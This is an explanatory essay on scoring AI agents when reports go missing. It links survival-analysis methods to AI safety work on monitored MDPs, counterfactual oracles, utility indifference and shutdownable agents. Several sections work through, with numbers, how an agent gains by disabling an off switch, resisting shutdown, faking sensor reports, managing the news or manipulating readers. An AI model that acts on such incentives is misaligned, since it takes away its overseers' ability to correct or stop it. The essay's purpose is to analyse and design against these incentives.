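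The algorithm can still make the survivors-only mistake, because it is pessimistic only about actions whose reward has never appeared and otherwise averages the rewards it has seen. If each of the four plans were a single action, then after enough trials it would correctly value Outage at 0.8 but overvalue Gamble at 0.9. To correct this, the designer has to treat the wrecked plant as a separate situation. The agent would then learn that Gamble leads there 40% of the time, never see a reward there, and assume the worst, which gives the correct value of 0.54. This works only if the agent can recognise the wrecked plant after the sensors have burned. The framework assumes it can, because only rewards are ever hidden.

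### Guessing unseen rewards from seen ones

A large problem has too many situations for an agent to try each one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to predict unseen rewards from seen ones. A simulated robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. When it could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, it learned to water plants about equally well in both halves. An agent that learned about each situation separately could not have done this, because it would have had no evidence about the right half.

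The researchers then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where the robot lost a point for each one it watered. The robot had never seen a cactus on the monitored side, and it watered them about as often as it watered plants. Its squared prediction error was more than two billion times larger for unseen rewards than for seen ones, whereas without the cacti the two errors had been almost equal.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Such networks tend to agree about familiar objects and disagree about new ones. In the most cautious setting, each round of training drew ten networks and improved the policy according to the one that rated it worst. They tested this in a garden where the monitored side had plants and cacti, and the unmonitored side had these and unfamiliar plants. An ordinary robot watered one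 unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered the plants on the monitored side. The code for that kind was the exact opposite of a cactus's, which apparently made it look like an unusually good plant. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot did, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often.

This is milder than assuming the lowest value on the scale, because the robot assumes only the worst that is plausible according to at least one of its networks. It therefore keeps doing things that it has good reason to think are harmless. But the protection depends on the networks disagreeing, so if they all make the same mistake about something absent from their training data, the robot won't be cautious about it.

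### What pessimism costs

Choosing by the lower bound means rejecting Outage, the best of the four plans. A plan's lower bound can't be higher than the share of its reports that arrive, so a plan whose reports arrive in 70% of cases or fewer can't beat Careful, even if every result is perfect.

An agent can also raise its score by protecting the measurement instead of improving the result. Suppose it could prevent the harmless fault in Outage by diverting effort to backup cables and guards, but this would lower the true result from 0.8 to 0.5. Every report would arrive, so the lower bound would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and the agent would choose the worse result. If only one report in ten arrived without this protection, the agent would give up almost 90% of the true value to get them all.

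Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments show this incentive in a mild form. In one, the robot could monitor its reward for a penalty of 0.2 per step. The best policy was to stop monitoring once it knew how to water plants. When the researchers counted unseen rewards as 0, the robot learned to monitor its reward at every step, because watering a dry plant counted for nothing unless it saw the reward. The robot that predicted its unseen rewards soon stopped monitoring.

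Shutdown creates a more dangerous version of the same incentive. A machine that earns 0.7 an hour for 100 hours scores 70. If someone switches it off after ten hours and the evaluator counts each hour without observations as 0, it scores 7. The machine can gain 63 points by disabling the switch, even if the person had a good reason to use it. The simulated lander that learned to avoid emergency stops above all else was responding to the same kind of difference in score.

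Making the scale more realistic strengthens these incentives. If a catastrophe is really worth −100, the scale must go down to −100, as the perilous environment showed. The evaluator then has to count each silent hour as −100, and the machine that someone switched off scores 7 − 90 × 100 = −8,993. Small faults also lower scores much more. The share of reports that a plan worth 0.8 can lose and still beat Careful falls from 12.5% to about one in a thousand. The evaluator cannot set a minimum that is both low enough to deter catastrophes and high enough to tolerate faults and shutdowns.

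One way to reduce the problem is to give the agent a task that ends. Suppose the score depends only on whether a parcel arrived by noon. Once the delivery is on record, even the worst continuation can't lower the score, so the agent loses nothing if someone switches it off. Before then, it would still have a reason to resist shutdown.

Monitored Markov decision processes are another possible solution, because they attach the reward to the action and the situation in which it is taken. Once the agent has learned an action's value, it can use that value whether or not anyone is watching. In Kazemipour and colleagues' grid, the minimax-optimal policy even switches the monitor off to avoid the penalty for using it. The agent still has an incentive to seek monitoring while it is learning. A robot that values its future rewards may also resist shutdown simply because it can't earn them while it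 is off.

Pessimism does not penalize Fake. The theory of monitored processes excludes such a plan by assuming that the monitor never sends a false report. Pessimism can even make faking more attractive. If Gamble included a transmitter that sent a false report of 0.7 after every explosion, its lower bound would rise from 0.54 to 0.82, which is higher than Careful's.

### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

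Wyeth and Hutter concede that their reading "does not inherently justify pessimism in the face of ignorance". Not knowing what happened isn't evidence that it was bad. They suggest looking instead for a philosophically justified form of normalisation, although ordinary normalisation gives the risky action in the perilous environment its highest value, 2.

If a disaster would be bad enough, ordinary expected value can favor Careful, just as assuming the worst does. Suppose a plan reports in half its runs, which average 0.8, and each silent run is either harmless, and also worth 0.8, or a disaster. If a disaster is worth 0, the plan has a higher expected value than Careful as long as fewer than 25% of the silent runs are disasters. If a disaster is worth −100, the limit is about 0.2%. An evaluator who can't rule out disasters to that degree should choose Careful on expected value alone. The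 two methods disagree when there is strong evidence that the silence is harmless, for example if an electrician had traced Outage's fault to a loose plug.

Assuming the worst also protects against a search that exploits errors in the scores. If the reports are honest, the predicted chances are right and the scale goes low enough, a plan's lower bound cannot exceed its true average. So if Careful is among the options, the plan with the highest lower bound must have a true average of at least 0.7, however many plans the search considers. Averaging the survivors does not guarantee this, and the lower bound no longer does once the search finds a plan like Fake.

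## Asking what would have been observed if measurement had continued

An evaluator who assumes the worst gives Outage half its true value, although its silent runs went as well as the others. The evaluator could instead estimate what the missing reports would have shown and score that. In the general scoring formula, *r* is then the average of those estimated values. For Outage that average is 0.8. For Gamble it is either 0 or 0.9, depending on what the evaluator imagines.

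### Two ways to imagine the missing report

Suppose that Gamble's disaster is a reactor explosion that destroys the cameras. The phrase "what the cameras would have shown if they hadn't failed" then has two readings. The evaluator could imagine that the cameras were armoured and kept filming. They would have shown a wrecked plant, worth 0, so Gamble scores its true average of 0.54. The evaluator could also imagine that the cameras survived because the reactor never exploded. If the run had then gone like the successful ones, they would have shown an outcome worth 0.9, so Gamble scores 0.9.

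| Plan | True average | Instruments keep working | Disaster or fault never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gamble | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| Outage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Asking what working instruments would have reported ranks the three honest plans correctly. Gamble doesn't gain from losing bad reports, and a harmless fault doesn't lower Outage's score. No fixed value, survivors-only average or lower bound avoids both errors. Fake still scores 1 because its sensors never stopped reporting.

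If the evaluator imagines that the disaster was prevented, the score also depends on how it was prevented. Suppose a safety valve, which neither plan includes, would have halted the reaction and left a half-finished batch worth 0.3. Gamble would then score 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is below Careful's 0.7, so the choice between the plans would depend on the imagined valve.

A designer can have the right quantity in mind and still ask a predictor for a different one. Suppose the designer tells a video model that the camera is still running at noon and asks for the footage. In the training data, a running camera is evidence that nothing has exploded, so the model predicts footage of a successful run. The designer has asked for E[*M* | *O* = 1, *a*], which is 0.9, but wanted E[*M* | do(*O* = 1), *a*], which is 0.54, where "do" means that someone forces the report to arrive and changes nothing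 else.

The imaginary camera should only record. If it also sent live pictures to the operators, they might put the fire out, and the evaluator would score a better outcome than the real one.

Some measurements couldn't continue after a disaster, even hypothetically, because they depend on people the disaster would kill. If the score is the operators' satisfaction a year later, it would be truncated by death, and imagining that measurement continued means imagining that the operators lived. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, raise a similar objection to estimating the quality of life that dead patients would have had.

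### When an explosion counts as censoring

Survival analysts call the comparison that assumes no disaster occurs the *controlled direct effect*. It is the difference a treatment would make to the event of interest if researchers somehow eliminated every competing event. In a prostate cancer trial, it is the difference the treatment would make to cancer deaths if nobody died of anything else.

Analysts have long disagreed about whether competing events are a form of censoring. Young and colleagues say it depends on the question, and define a censoring event as one that leaves the outcome under study unknown. If researchers are studying a world without heart disease, a fatal heart attack is censoring, because nobody knows whether the patient would have died of cancer in that world. If they are studying the real world, it isn't censoring, because a dead patient certainly won't die of cancer.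 Likewise, an evaluator who logs a reactor explosion as lost data and averages the remaining reports is estimating Gamble's value in a world without explosions, perhaps without meaning to.

Medical researchers have a good reason to want the direct effect. A drug that causes fatal heart attacks can look good in a plain count of cancer deaths, because some patients die before cancer can kill them, but it can't look good this way in the direct effect. However, the direct effect requires a definite way to eliminate the other deaths, and nobody has one. Even when a competing event can be prevented, it may be wrong to always prevent it. In a study of infections caught in hospital, going home is a competing event, but no hospital would keep every patient who has recovered.

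Young and colleagues point out that reporting the treatment's effect on both events can expose the problem. For Gamble, the two figures would be 0.9 when nothing explodes and a 40% chance of an explosion. The 0.9 is the wrong score for the plan as it stands, but it might be useful to an engineer who knows how to make the reactor safe, since it suggests what a redesigned plan could achieve.

### Splitting an action into two parts

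Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Separable effects for causal inference in the presence of competing events*, imagine a different drug instead of a world without other deaths. They treat the real drug as having two parts, one that affects the outcome of interest and one that affects survival.

One example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), an estrogen treatment for prostate cancer. It suppresses testosterone, which reduces deaths from the cancer, but it also increases the production of clotting factors, which raises the risk of fatal heart disease. Castration and some other hormone drugs stop testosterone production without the added risk to the heart. Giving DES together with testosterone would leave roughly only the second effect. Researchers could therefore run a trial with four groups, in which patients receive a treatment with both effects, neither, only the first, or only the second.

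The *separable direct effect* is the effect of changing the outcome part while holding the survival part fixed. The *separable indirect effect* is the effect of changing the survival part while holding the outcome part fixed. The drug's total effect is the sum of one separable direct effect and one separable indirect effect.

An ordinary trial has only two of the four groups. To estimate the others, researchers need two *dismissible component conditions*, which apply to patients who are still alive and have the same recorded characteristics:

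- The survival part makes no difference to their rate of cancer deaths.
- The outcome part makes no difference to their rate of other deaths.

Researchers can then combine the placebo group's rate of other deaths with the drug group's rate of cancer deaths, both taken from the ordinary trial. Stensrud and colleagues use an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group. With the drug, 150 die of other causes and 100 of the cancer. With a placebo, 50 die of other causes and 200 of the cancer. If, for simplicity, the other deaths all come first, a drug without the heart risk would leave 950 patients alive at that point, as the placebo does. Of those, 100/850 would die of the cancer, as in the drug group, or about 112 patients. So of the 100 cancer deaths that the drug seems to prevent, about 88 reflect its effect on the cancer. The other 12 or so are avoided only because more patients die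 of something else first.

Stensrud and colleagues used data from a trial that gave 125 patients high-dose DES and 127 a placebo. They estimated that 21% of patients on the placebo would die of prostate cancer within three years, against 14% on DES. If DES had no effect on other deaths, they estimated that the figure for DES would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 21%. Most of the drug's apparent benefit was therefore real. The 15% estimate would be biased if something unrecorded, such as smoking, affected both kinds of death.

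How cleanly an action splits depends on its causes and effects. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings*, distinguish three situations:

- **Full isolation:** the outcome part can affect survival only by changing the outcome, and the survival part can affect the outcome only by changing survival.
- **Partial isolation:** only one of those two restrictions holds. For example, one part of a blood-pressure treatment may act only on the kidneys, while the rest lowers blood pressure, which affects both kidney injury and death.
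- **No isolation:** both parts act on shared causes of the outcome and survival. If they act on the same shared cause, the dismissible component conditions fail, whatever the researchers record.

A recording outage can be easy to separate from the result being measured. Suppose the motors in a chemical process overload the circuit that powers the recorder. The chemistry determines the result and the electrical load determines whether a report arrives, so an engineer can separate the two by moving the recorder to another circuit.

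Gamble doesn't split this way. Suppose running the reactor hot produces the good yield and also causes the explosions. An explosion both ruins the result and destroys the cameras, so it is a shared cause of the outcome and the missing report. If an analyst applied the method anyway, taking the results from Gamble's surviving runs and the survival rate from Careful, the answer would be 0.9 × 100% = 0.9. That is the value of a hot reactor that never explodes, which nobody knows how to build. An armoured camera would survive an explosion that damaged the plant. But the old records can't show what it would have filmed, because they come only from runs that didn't explode.

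Medicine has similar cases. Statins appear to reduce deaths from heart disease by lowering cholesterol, and any protection they give against dementia probably works the same way. To separate the two effects, Stensrud and colleagues had to imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small blood vessels of the brain. They warn that it is hard to judge whether the conditions hold when a split is this far-fetched.

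The method also extends to outcomes that exist only for survivors, such as quality of life. *Conditional separable effects* (Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, 2020) describes a chemotherapy with two parts. One attacks the tumour, and the other causes diarrhoea and mouth ulcers but doesn't affect survival. The same patients then survive with or without the side effects, so researchers can fairly compare the survivors' quality of life. It is as if doctors gave the first part, waited to see who lived, and then gave the second. If the side effects shorten some lives, the two groups of survivors contain different people, and Stensrud and colleagues doubt that comparing them answers a clear question.

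### Events the action cannot influence

The chemotherapy comparison is fair because the side effects have no influence on who survives. The same principle applies to oversight. An evaluator can score only some of the cases without giving the agent a reason to change the selection, as long as the action can't affect which cases those are. A simple causal diagram shows the difference:

```
action    →  explosion      →  report arrives  →  score
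action    →  result         →  score
coin toss →  case selected  →  score
```

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the agent's reward. The arrival of a report lies on such a path, but the coin toss that selects a case doesn't, because no arrow runs from the decision to the coin.

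The paper's own example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts can affect clicks by changing the user's opinions, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and their clicks easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

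A designer can use the rule to find where an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. In Outage, the arrival of a report is on the path, but losing reports doesn't raise the survivors-only average because the lost results are as good as the others.

A score can be misleading even when the action can't influence which observations are selected. Suppose an evaluator tests delivery drones only on calm days. The drones can't change the weather, but the evaluator will overrate a drone that crashes in wind. Choosing the days at random avoids this bias too.

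The agent also mustn't know in advance which cases count. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes only during the test. One defence is to choose at random which cases count after the agent has acted. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* gives this as the defining feature of "counterfactual oversight".

Selecting runs at random does not recover the lost reports, though. If a coin toss selects half of Gamble's runs, 40% of the selected runs still lose their reports, and the rest still average 0.9. The coin toss helps if it decides which runs get a recorder that can survive an explosion, and if only those runs count toward the score. Gamble then scores 0.54, and wrecking the ordinary cameras does not raise its score.

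### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use random selection to make an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, less manipulative. An oracle's answer can change the thing it describes. If a trusted oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and cause the bankruptcy. An oracle rewarded for accuracy may therefore learn to make predictions that come true because people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that some possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement.

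Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. With a small probability, a random draw hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automated checker waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

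The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true figure and *o* is the answer. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, such as −(*F* − *o*)², whose average is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Since only erasures count, the best answer is E[*F* | erasure]. Nobody reads the answer in an erasure, so it can't affect *F* there.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with two diagrams. In the diagram where people read the answer, no arrow leads to the reward. In the other, the oracle can earn a reward, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. So the oracle has no way to influence the world when it has an incentive to.

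Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did read it, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody read the prediction, and its error on unread predictions fell to zero. Its error on published predictions stayed above zero, because even an oracle that predicts unread profits perfectly has an average squared error of about 19 on published ones. An oracle rewarded for published predictions would instead predict 10.5 for the same company, which would be correct because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate when its predictions are published, but it has no incentive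 to manipulate its readers.

The design does not score anything that happens because people read the answer. In the experiment, that was only extra profit equal to 30% of what each company would have earned anyway. But suppose the answer is a recipe for a chemical that explodes when someone makes it. Nobody makes the chemical if nobody reads the recipe, so no scored episode contains an explosion, and the oracle has no incentive to cause or avoid one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the oracle to questions that the checker can settle during an erasure. For example, an answer about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the episodes where nobody reads the answer.

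Suppose people carried out Gamble in every episode, whatever the oracle answered, and asked the oracle to predict the result. The checker would still need to see that result. If the explosion destroyed the checker and the oracle then got 0, the oracle's expected reward in an erasure would be

0.6 × −(0.9 − *o*)² + 0.4 × 0

which is highest at *o* = 0.9. The oracle can't cause an explosion with an answer that nobody reads, but it still learns to report the survivors-only average. Random selection has removed the incentive without recovering the missing data.

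The checker must also be impossible to manipulate, and people must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design is also slow to train because the oracle learns only from randomly selected episodes, as the title of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* indicates. If one answer in a hundred is a training episode, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99.

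Two variations remove parts of the design. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concludes that the oracle doesn't need a reward, because a plain sequence predictor can forecast the next observation on the assumption that an erasure will happen. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the system's planning model. People can then read every answer, but the answers are only as good as the model's representation of a world in which nobody reads them.

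### Recorders built to survive

Engineers can sometimes build a real version of the imaginary armoured camera. Airliners, for example, carry flight recorders designed to survive a crash. After Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, search teams took almost two years to recover its recorders from the sea floor, but the data were still readable. The aircraft had also sent automatic fault messages by satellite in its last minutes, so investigators had some data in the meantime.

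A recorder doesn't have to survive every disaster to be useful. If it survives a share *s* of Gamble's disasters and the evaluator averages the reports that arrive, Gamble scores

0.54 / (0.6 + 0.4*s*)

This falls below Careful's 0.7 once *s* is above about 43%, so an off-site recorder that captured only half of the explosions would correct the choice between these two plans.

Early transmission protects the readings already sent, but not those from the disaster itself. If a reactor runs perfectly until the instant it explodes, every reading it transmits will be good. An armoured recorder can also miss the disaster if it depends on something more fragile. In the Jeju Air crash in South Korea in December 2024, both flight recorders stopped about four minutes before the impact.

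Several sensors are safer than one if they don't share a power supply, a network or a building. If five sensors each independently survive half of all disasters, at least one survives 97% of the time. But if one disaster in ten destroys all five, the figure drops to 87%, and adding more sensors of the same kind can't raise it above 90%. If Fake controls only the sensors on site, independent sensors elsewhere can also expose it, for example a camera across the river that would show the ruins.

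The disasters that destroy every recorder tend to be the largest, so the surviving records make disasters look milder than they are. Suppose that half of Gamble's disasters are local, are worth 0.2 and spare an off-site recorder, while the other half are worth 0 and destroy it. The true average is 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58. The reports that arrive average 0.58 / 0.8 = 0.725, which is high enough for Gamble to beat Careful.

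If the evaluator averages only the reports that arrive, protecting the recorder better can even lead it to favor bigger explosions. A plan scores 0.54 if its explosions spare the off-site recorder, but 0.9 if they destroy it. Scoring a missing report as 0 removes this incentive, and if the recorder rarely fails for harmless reasons, the rule will rarely lower a plan's score by mistake.

Moving the recorder farther away does not help if the catastrophe kills everyone. A satellite might keep filming, but nobody would be left to download the pictures. The evaluator would have to use a predictor beforehand to estimate what the satellite would show, and no footage of such an event exists to train the predictor on.

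## Comparing actions only where measurement would survive either one

An evaluator who can't work out what a destroyed camera would have shown can instead compare two actions only in cases where a report would arrive under either one. The ICH guideline calls this the "principal stratum" strategy. It compares the actions on the same cases, unlike averaging over survivors.

### Patients who would survive either treatment

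Wang, Zhou and Richardson (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, give the example of smoking and memory loss in old people. Researchers can't test the memory of someone who has died. If smoking kills the frailest smokers before the test, the smokers who take it will be unusually hardy, and smoking will look less harmful to memory than it is.

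To compare similar people, statisticians sort them into four groups, called *principal strata*, by what would happen to each person with and without the treatment (here, smoking).

| Stratum | With the treatment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | Lives | Lives |
| Protected | Lives | Dies |
| Harmed | Dies | Lives |
| Doomed | Dies | Dies |

Both outcomes exist only for the always-survivors. The *survivor average causal effect* is the average difference the treatment makes to them:

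E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *S*(1) = *S*(0) = 1]

Here *Y*(1) and *S*(1) are a person's outcome and survival with the treatment, and *Y*(0) and *S*(0) are the same things without it.

Nobody can list the always-survivors, because we can see whether each patient lives with the treatment or without it, but not both. A treated patient who lives could be an always-survivor or protected, and an untreated patient who lives could be an always-survivor or harmed.

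Researchers therefore need assumptions, most commonly *monotonicity*, the assumption that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Suppose 80% of treated patients live and 60% of untreated ones do. Under monotonicity, 60% of all patients are always-survivors and 20% are protected. All the untreated survivors are then always-survivors, but a quarter of the treated survivors are protected patients. If the treated survivors average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the always-survivors among them could average anywhere from 0.6 to 0.93.

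A further assumption can reduce this range to a single value. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*, assume that among patients with the same recorded characteristics who would live with the treatment, the outcome with treatment is unrelated to whether the patient would have lived without it. Researchers can then match each untreated survivor with a similar treated survivor.

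Wang, Zhou and Richardson instead use a *substitution variable*, a recorded characteristic that helps predict a patient's stratum but has no further effect on the outcome. Suppose always-survivors make up 90% of treated survivors in one town and 50% in another, and the average outcome among treated survivors is 0.68 in the first town and 0.60 in the second. If the town makes no other difference, the always-survivors must average 0.7 and the protected patients 0.5.

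Zehavi and Nevo acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are unfalsifiable. They concern what would happen to the same patient under two treatments, and no trial can show both outcomes. Monotonicity is especially doubtful in trials of acute diseases, because running such a trial would usually be unethical if researchers already believed that one treatment saved more lives. Zhao and colleagues object on practical grounds that the always-survivors are often healthier than other patients and a doctor can't tell who they are, so advice based on them could harm everyone else.

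An evaluator with a good simulator could run both plans from the same state, with the same random numbers, and see which reports arrive. But a simulator that shows which runs explode also shows the damage, so the evaluator would have no reason to leave those runs out of the comparison.

### Gamble beats Careful

Careful always delivers a report and Gamble does so in 60% of cases, so 60% of cases would report under either plan. In those cases Gamble is worth 0.9 and Careful 0.7, and Gamble wins by 0.2. The true difference over all cases is

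0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7) + 0.4 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.12 − 0.28 = −0.16

The rule drops the second term, which contains all the disasters. Better data wouldn't fix this, because the comparison is already exact for the cases it covers.

The rule does improve on the survivors-only average in one way, because hiding bad results no longer gives a plan an advantage by itself. In the plan from earlier, half the results are worth 1 and half 0.8, and hiding the 0.8s raises the survivors-only average from 0.9 to 1. Under this rule, a comparison between the plan that hides them and the plan that doesn't uses only the cases worth 1, so the two plans tie. But the rule doesn't penalize hiding bad results either, so the plan that hides them ranks higher if it does even slightly better in the remaining cases.

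The rule also doesn't give each plan a score, which makes it hard to use in a search. Suppose we would get measurements from one plan in sun and rain, from another in rain and snow, and from a third in snow and sun. The first could beat the second in rain, the second could beat the third in snow, and the third could beat the first in sun, so no plan would be best.

### Counting the time that one treatment adds

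Zhao and colleagues divide each patient's time into two periods instead of dividing the patients into groups. If someone would live for six months on one drug and twelve on another, the first six months are the *guaranteed survival* period and the next six are the *extended survival* period. The analysis includes every patient, even those who would die early on one of the drugs.

The guaranteed-survival measure is the average difference in outcomes between the treatments while the patient would be alive under both. The extended-survival measure covers the time when the patient would be alive under only one. It adds the outcomes during that time if the new treatment provides it, and subtracts them if the old one does. Researchers can use the last reading in a period, the average reading, or the area under the curve, which multiplies quality of life by time. The drawback of the last reading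 is that, under the treatment with shorter survival, it may be taken just before death, when patients are at their worst.

If Gamble's disasters happen before the first reading, the measures split its comparison with Careful as follows:

| Part of the comparison | Gamble minus Careful |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed survival | 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7) = +0.12 |
| Extended survival | −0.4 × 0.7 = −0.28 |
| Sum | −0.16 |

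The extended-survival measure adds back what Careful achieves in the cases where Gamble would have destroyed everything. But adding the two measures amounts to scoring every missing report as 0. This is correct for disasters only because a disaster is worth 0, and it undervalues Outage.

Zhao and colleagues reanalysed a trial of two chemotherapies in 487 men with advanced prostate cancer. The men who received docetaxel and estramustine survived longer than those who received mitoxantrone and prednisone, but had more serious side effects. Doctors measured quality of life on a scale from 0 to 100 at three, six and twelve months. The estimates below show how many more points quality of life improved on docetaxel than on mitoxantrone.

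| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors, at one year | 5.99 | −4.41 to 10.43 |
| Guaranteed survival, last reading | 4.28 | −3.17 to 9.13 |
| Guaranteed survival, average reading | 1.47 | −2.41 to 3.62 |
| Last reading while alive, whenever that was | 0.91 | −4.22 to 6.33 |

Doctors often treat five points as a meaningful difference, so the choice of measure could determine whether the drug seems to help. But every interval includes zero. The analysis also assumes that docetaxel never shortened anyone's life, which is questionable because the men who took it had more cardiovascular events.

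Docetaxel added about 0.6 months of life within the first year. Measured by the area under the curve, the guaranteed-survival estimate was +1.67 and the extended-survival estimate was −0.62. Their sum, 1.05, is also the result of comparing the area under each group's curve up to death.

The −0.62 measures the change from each man's quality of life at the start of the trial, so it doesn't mean that the extra time was worse than death. When Zhao and colleagues added the starting level back, the extra time was worth +1.60. An evaluator who added the two measures would therefore count the extra survival against the drug on the first scale and in its favour on the second. The same reversal happens when a designer subtracts a constant from every reward but leaves silence at 0.

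### Paying an agent as if nobody had switched it off

Researchers who study how to switch off AI agents have proposed neutrality for a different reason. They want an agent that has nothing to gain by resisting shutdown.

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for being switched off. As *Human Control* (2023) describes it, the agent has a normal utility *U*ₙ for its task, a shutdown utility *U*ₛ for switching off properly, and a compensating reward. In a simple version, the agent receives

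- *U*ₙ if nobody switches it off
- *U*ₛ + E[*U*ₙ | no shutdown] − E[*U*ₛ | shutdown] if somebody does

Suppose a machine earns 70 over 100 hours, but only 7 if someone switches it off after ten. A compensating reward of 63 for being switched off brings the 7 up to 70, which removes the machine's reason to disable the switch. Its average total is then E[*U*ₙ | no shutdown] whether it disables the switch or leaves it alone.

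*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent a reward equal to the value it would expect once it had reached the state where the button works. The agent may still gain by avoiding that state. The paper suggests instead giving the agent the value it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

Applied to missing reports, with *U*ₛ set to 0, this rule is the survivors-only average, so Gamble scores 0.9 again.

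*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that indifference to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to acting as if the event were certain not to happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the formula, in which the agent drops every history that contains the event and normalises the rest. This is why Gamble looked safe. But they require the event to be *unriggable*, meaning that nothing the agent does can change its probability, and the agent's actions do change the probability of Gamble's explosion.

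For events that the agent can influence, they replace the event with a hypothetical one. In their example, a robot hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. They would instead reward each drink according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. An evaluator could similarly count every case that would have produced a report under Careful. Choosing Gamble would then no longer remove cases from the comparison, but the evaluator still wouldn't know what had happened in the 40% without reports.

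Utility indifference also gives an agent no reason to keep its off switch working. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), in 2015 Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a shutdown button. They proved that the designs they considered failed the fourth, which is that the system must pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new agents it builds.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

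Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a different kind of neutrality. The agent can prefer one history to another if shutdown comes after the same number of steps in both. It has no preference between histories of different lengths, meaning that it chooses between them at random, however much better one is.

In practice an agent chooses between actions with uncertain results. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves a condition called *Neutrality*. The agent chooses *X* over *Y* if both could end at the same set of times, *X* is at least as good as *Y* for each of those times, and *X* is better for at least one. A stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, says that it chooses *X* over *Y* if

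Σ*l* *u*ₗ(*X*) > Σ*l* *u*ₗ(*Y*)

where *u*ₗ is the expected utility if shutdown comes after *l* steps. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear.

In Thornley's main example, an agent wants only to make paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
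| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because that gives the agent one more paperclip in both columns. The neutral agent acts as if nothing could change its chance of being shut down. Thornley contrasts this with Armstrong's agent, which acts as if it would never be shut down and so would start a long project even if it almost certainly couldn't finish it.

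Disregarding these probabilities can also make the agent reckless. Suppose that an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of continuing if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not people switch it off. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

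A neutral agent may also have a reason to *manage the news*, that is, to arrange in advance for shutdown to depend on what it later learns. In one example, a coin toss determines whether a late shutdown brings a total of $2 or $5, and people will probably shut the agent down early after the lucky toss. If the agent first builds a robot to prevent that, the average among late shutdowns rises from $2.50 to $3.33, while early shutdowns still bring $2. Thornley replies that such commitments use resources, and that people can make them harder. Without such a commitment, the agent wouldn't spend resources to resist shutdown after seeing the coin. The survivors-only average can also give an agent a reason to manage the news.

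Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be richer for not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In a small grid world where pressing a button gives the agent three more steps to collect coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad also argues that the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown before a catastrophe needs more evidence, so neutrality may not be worth the lost opportunities.

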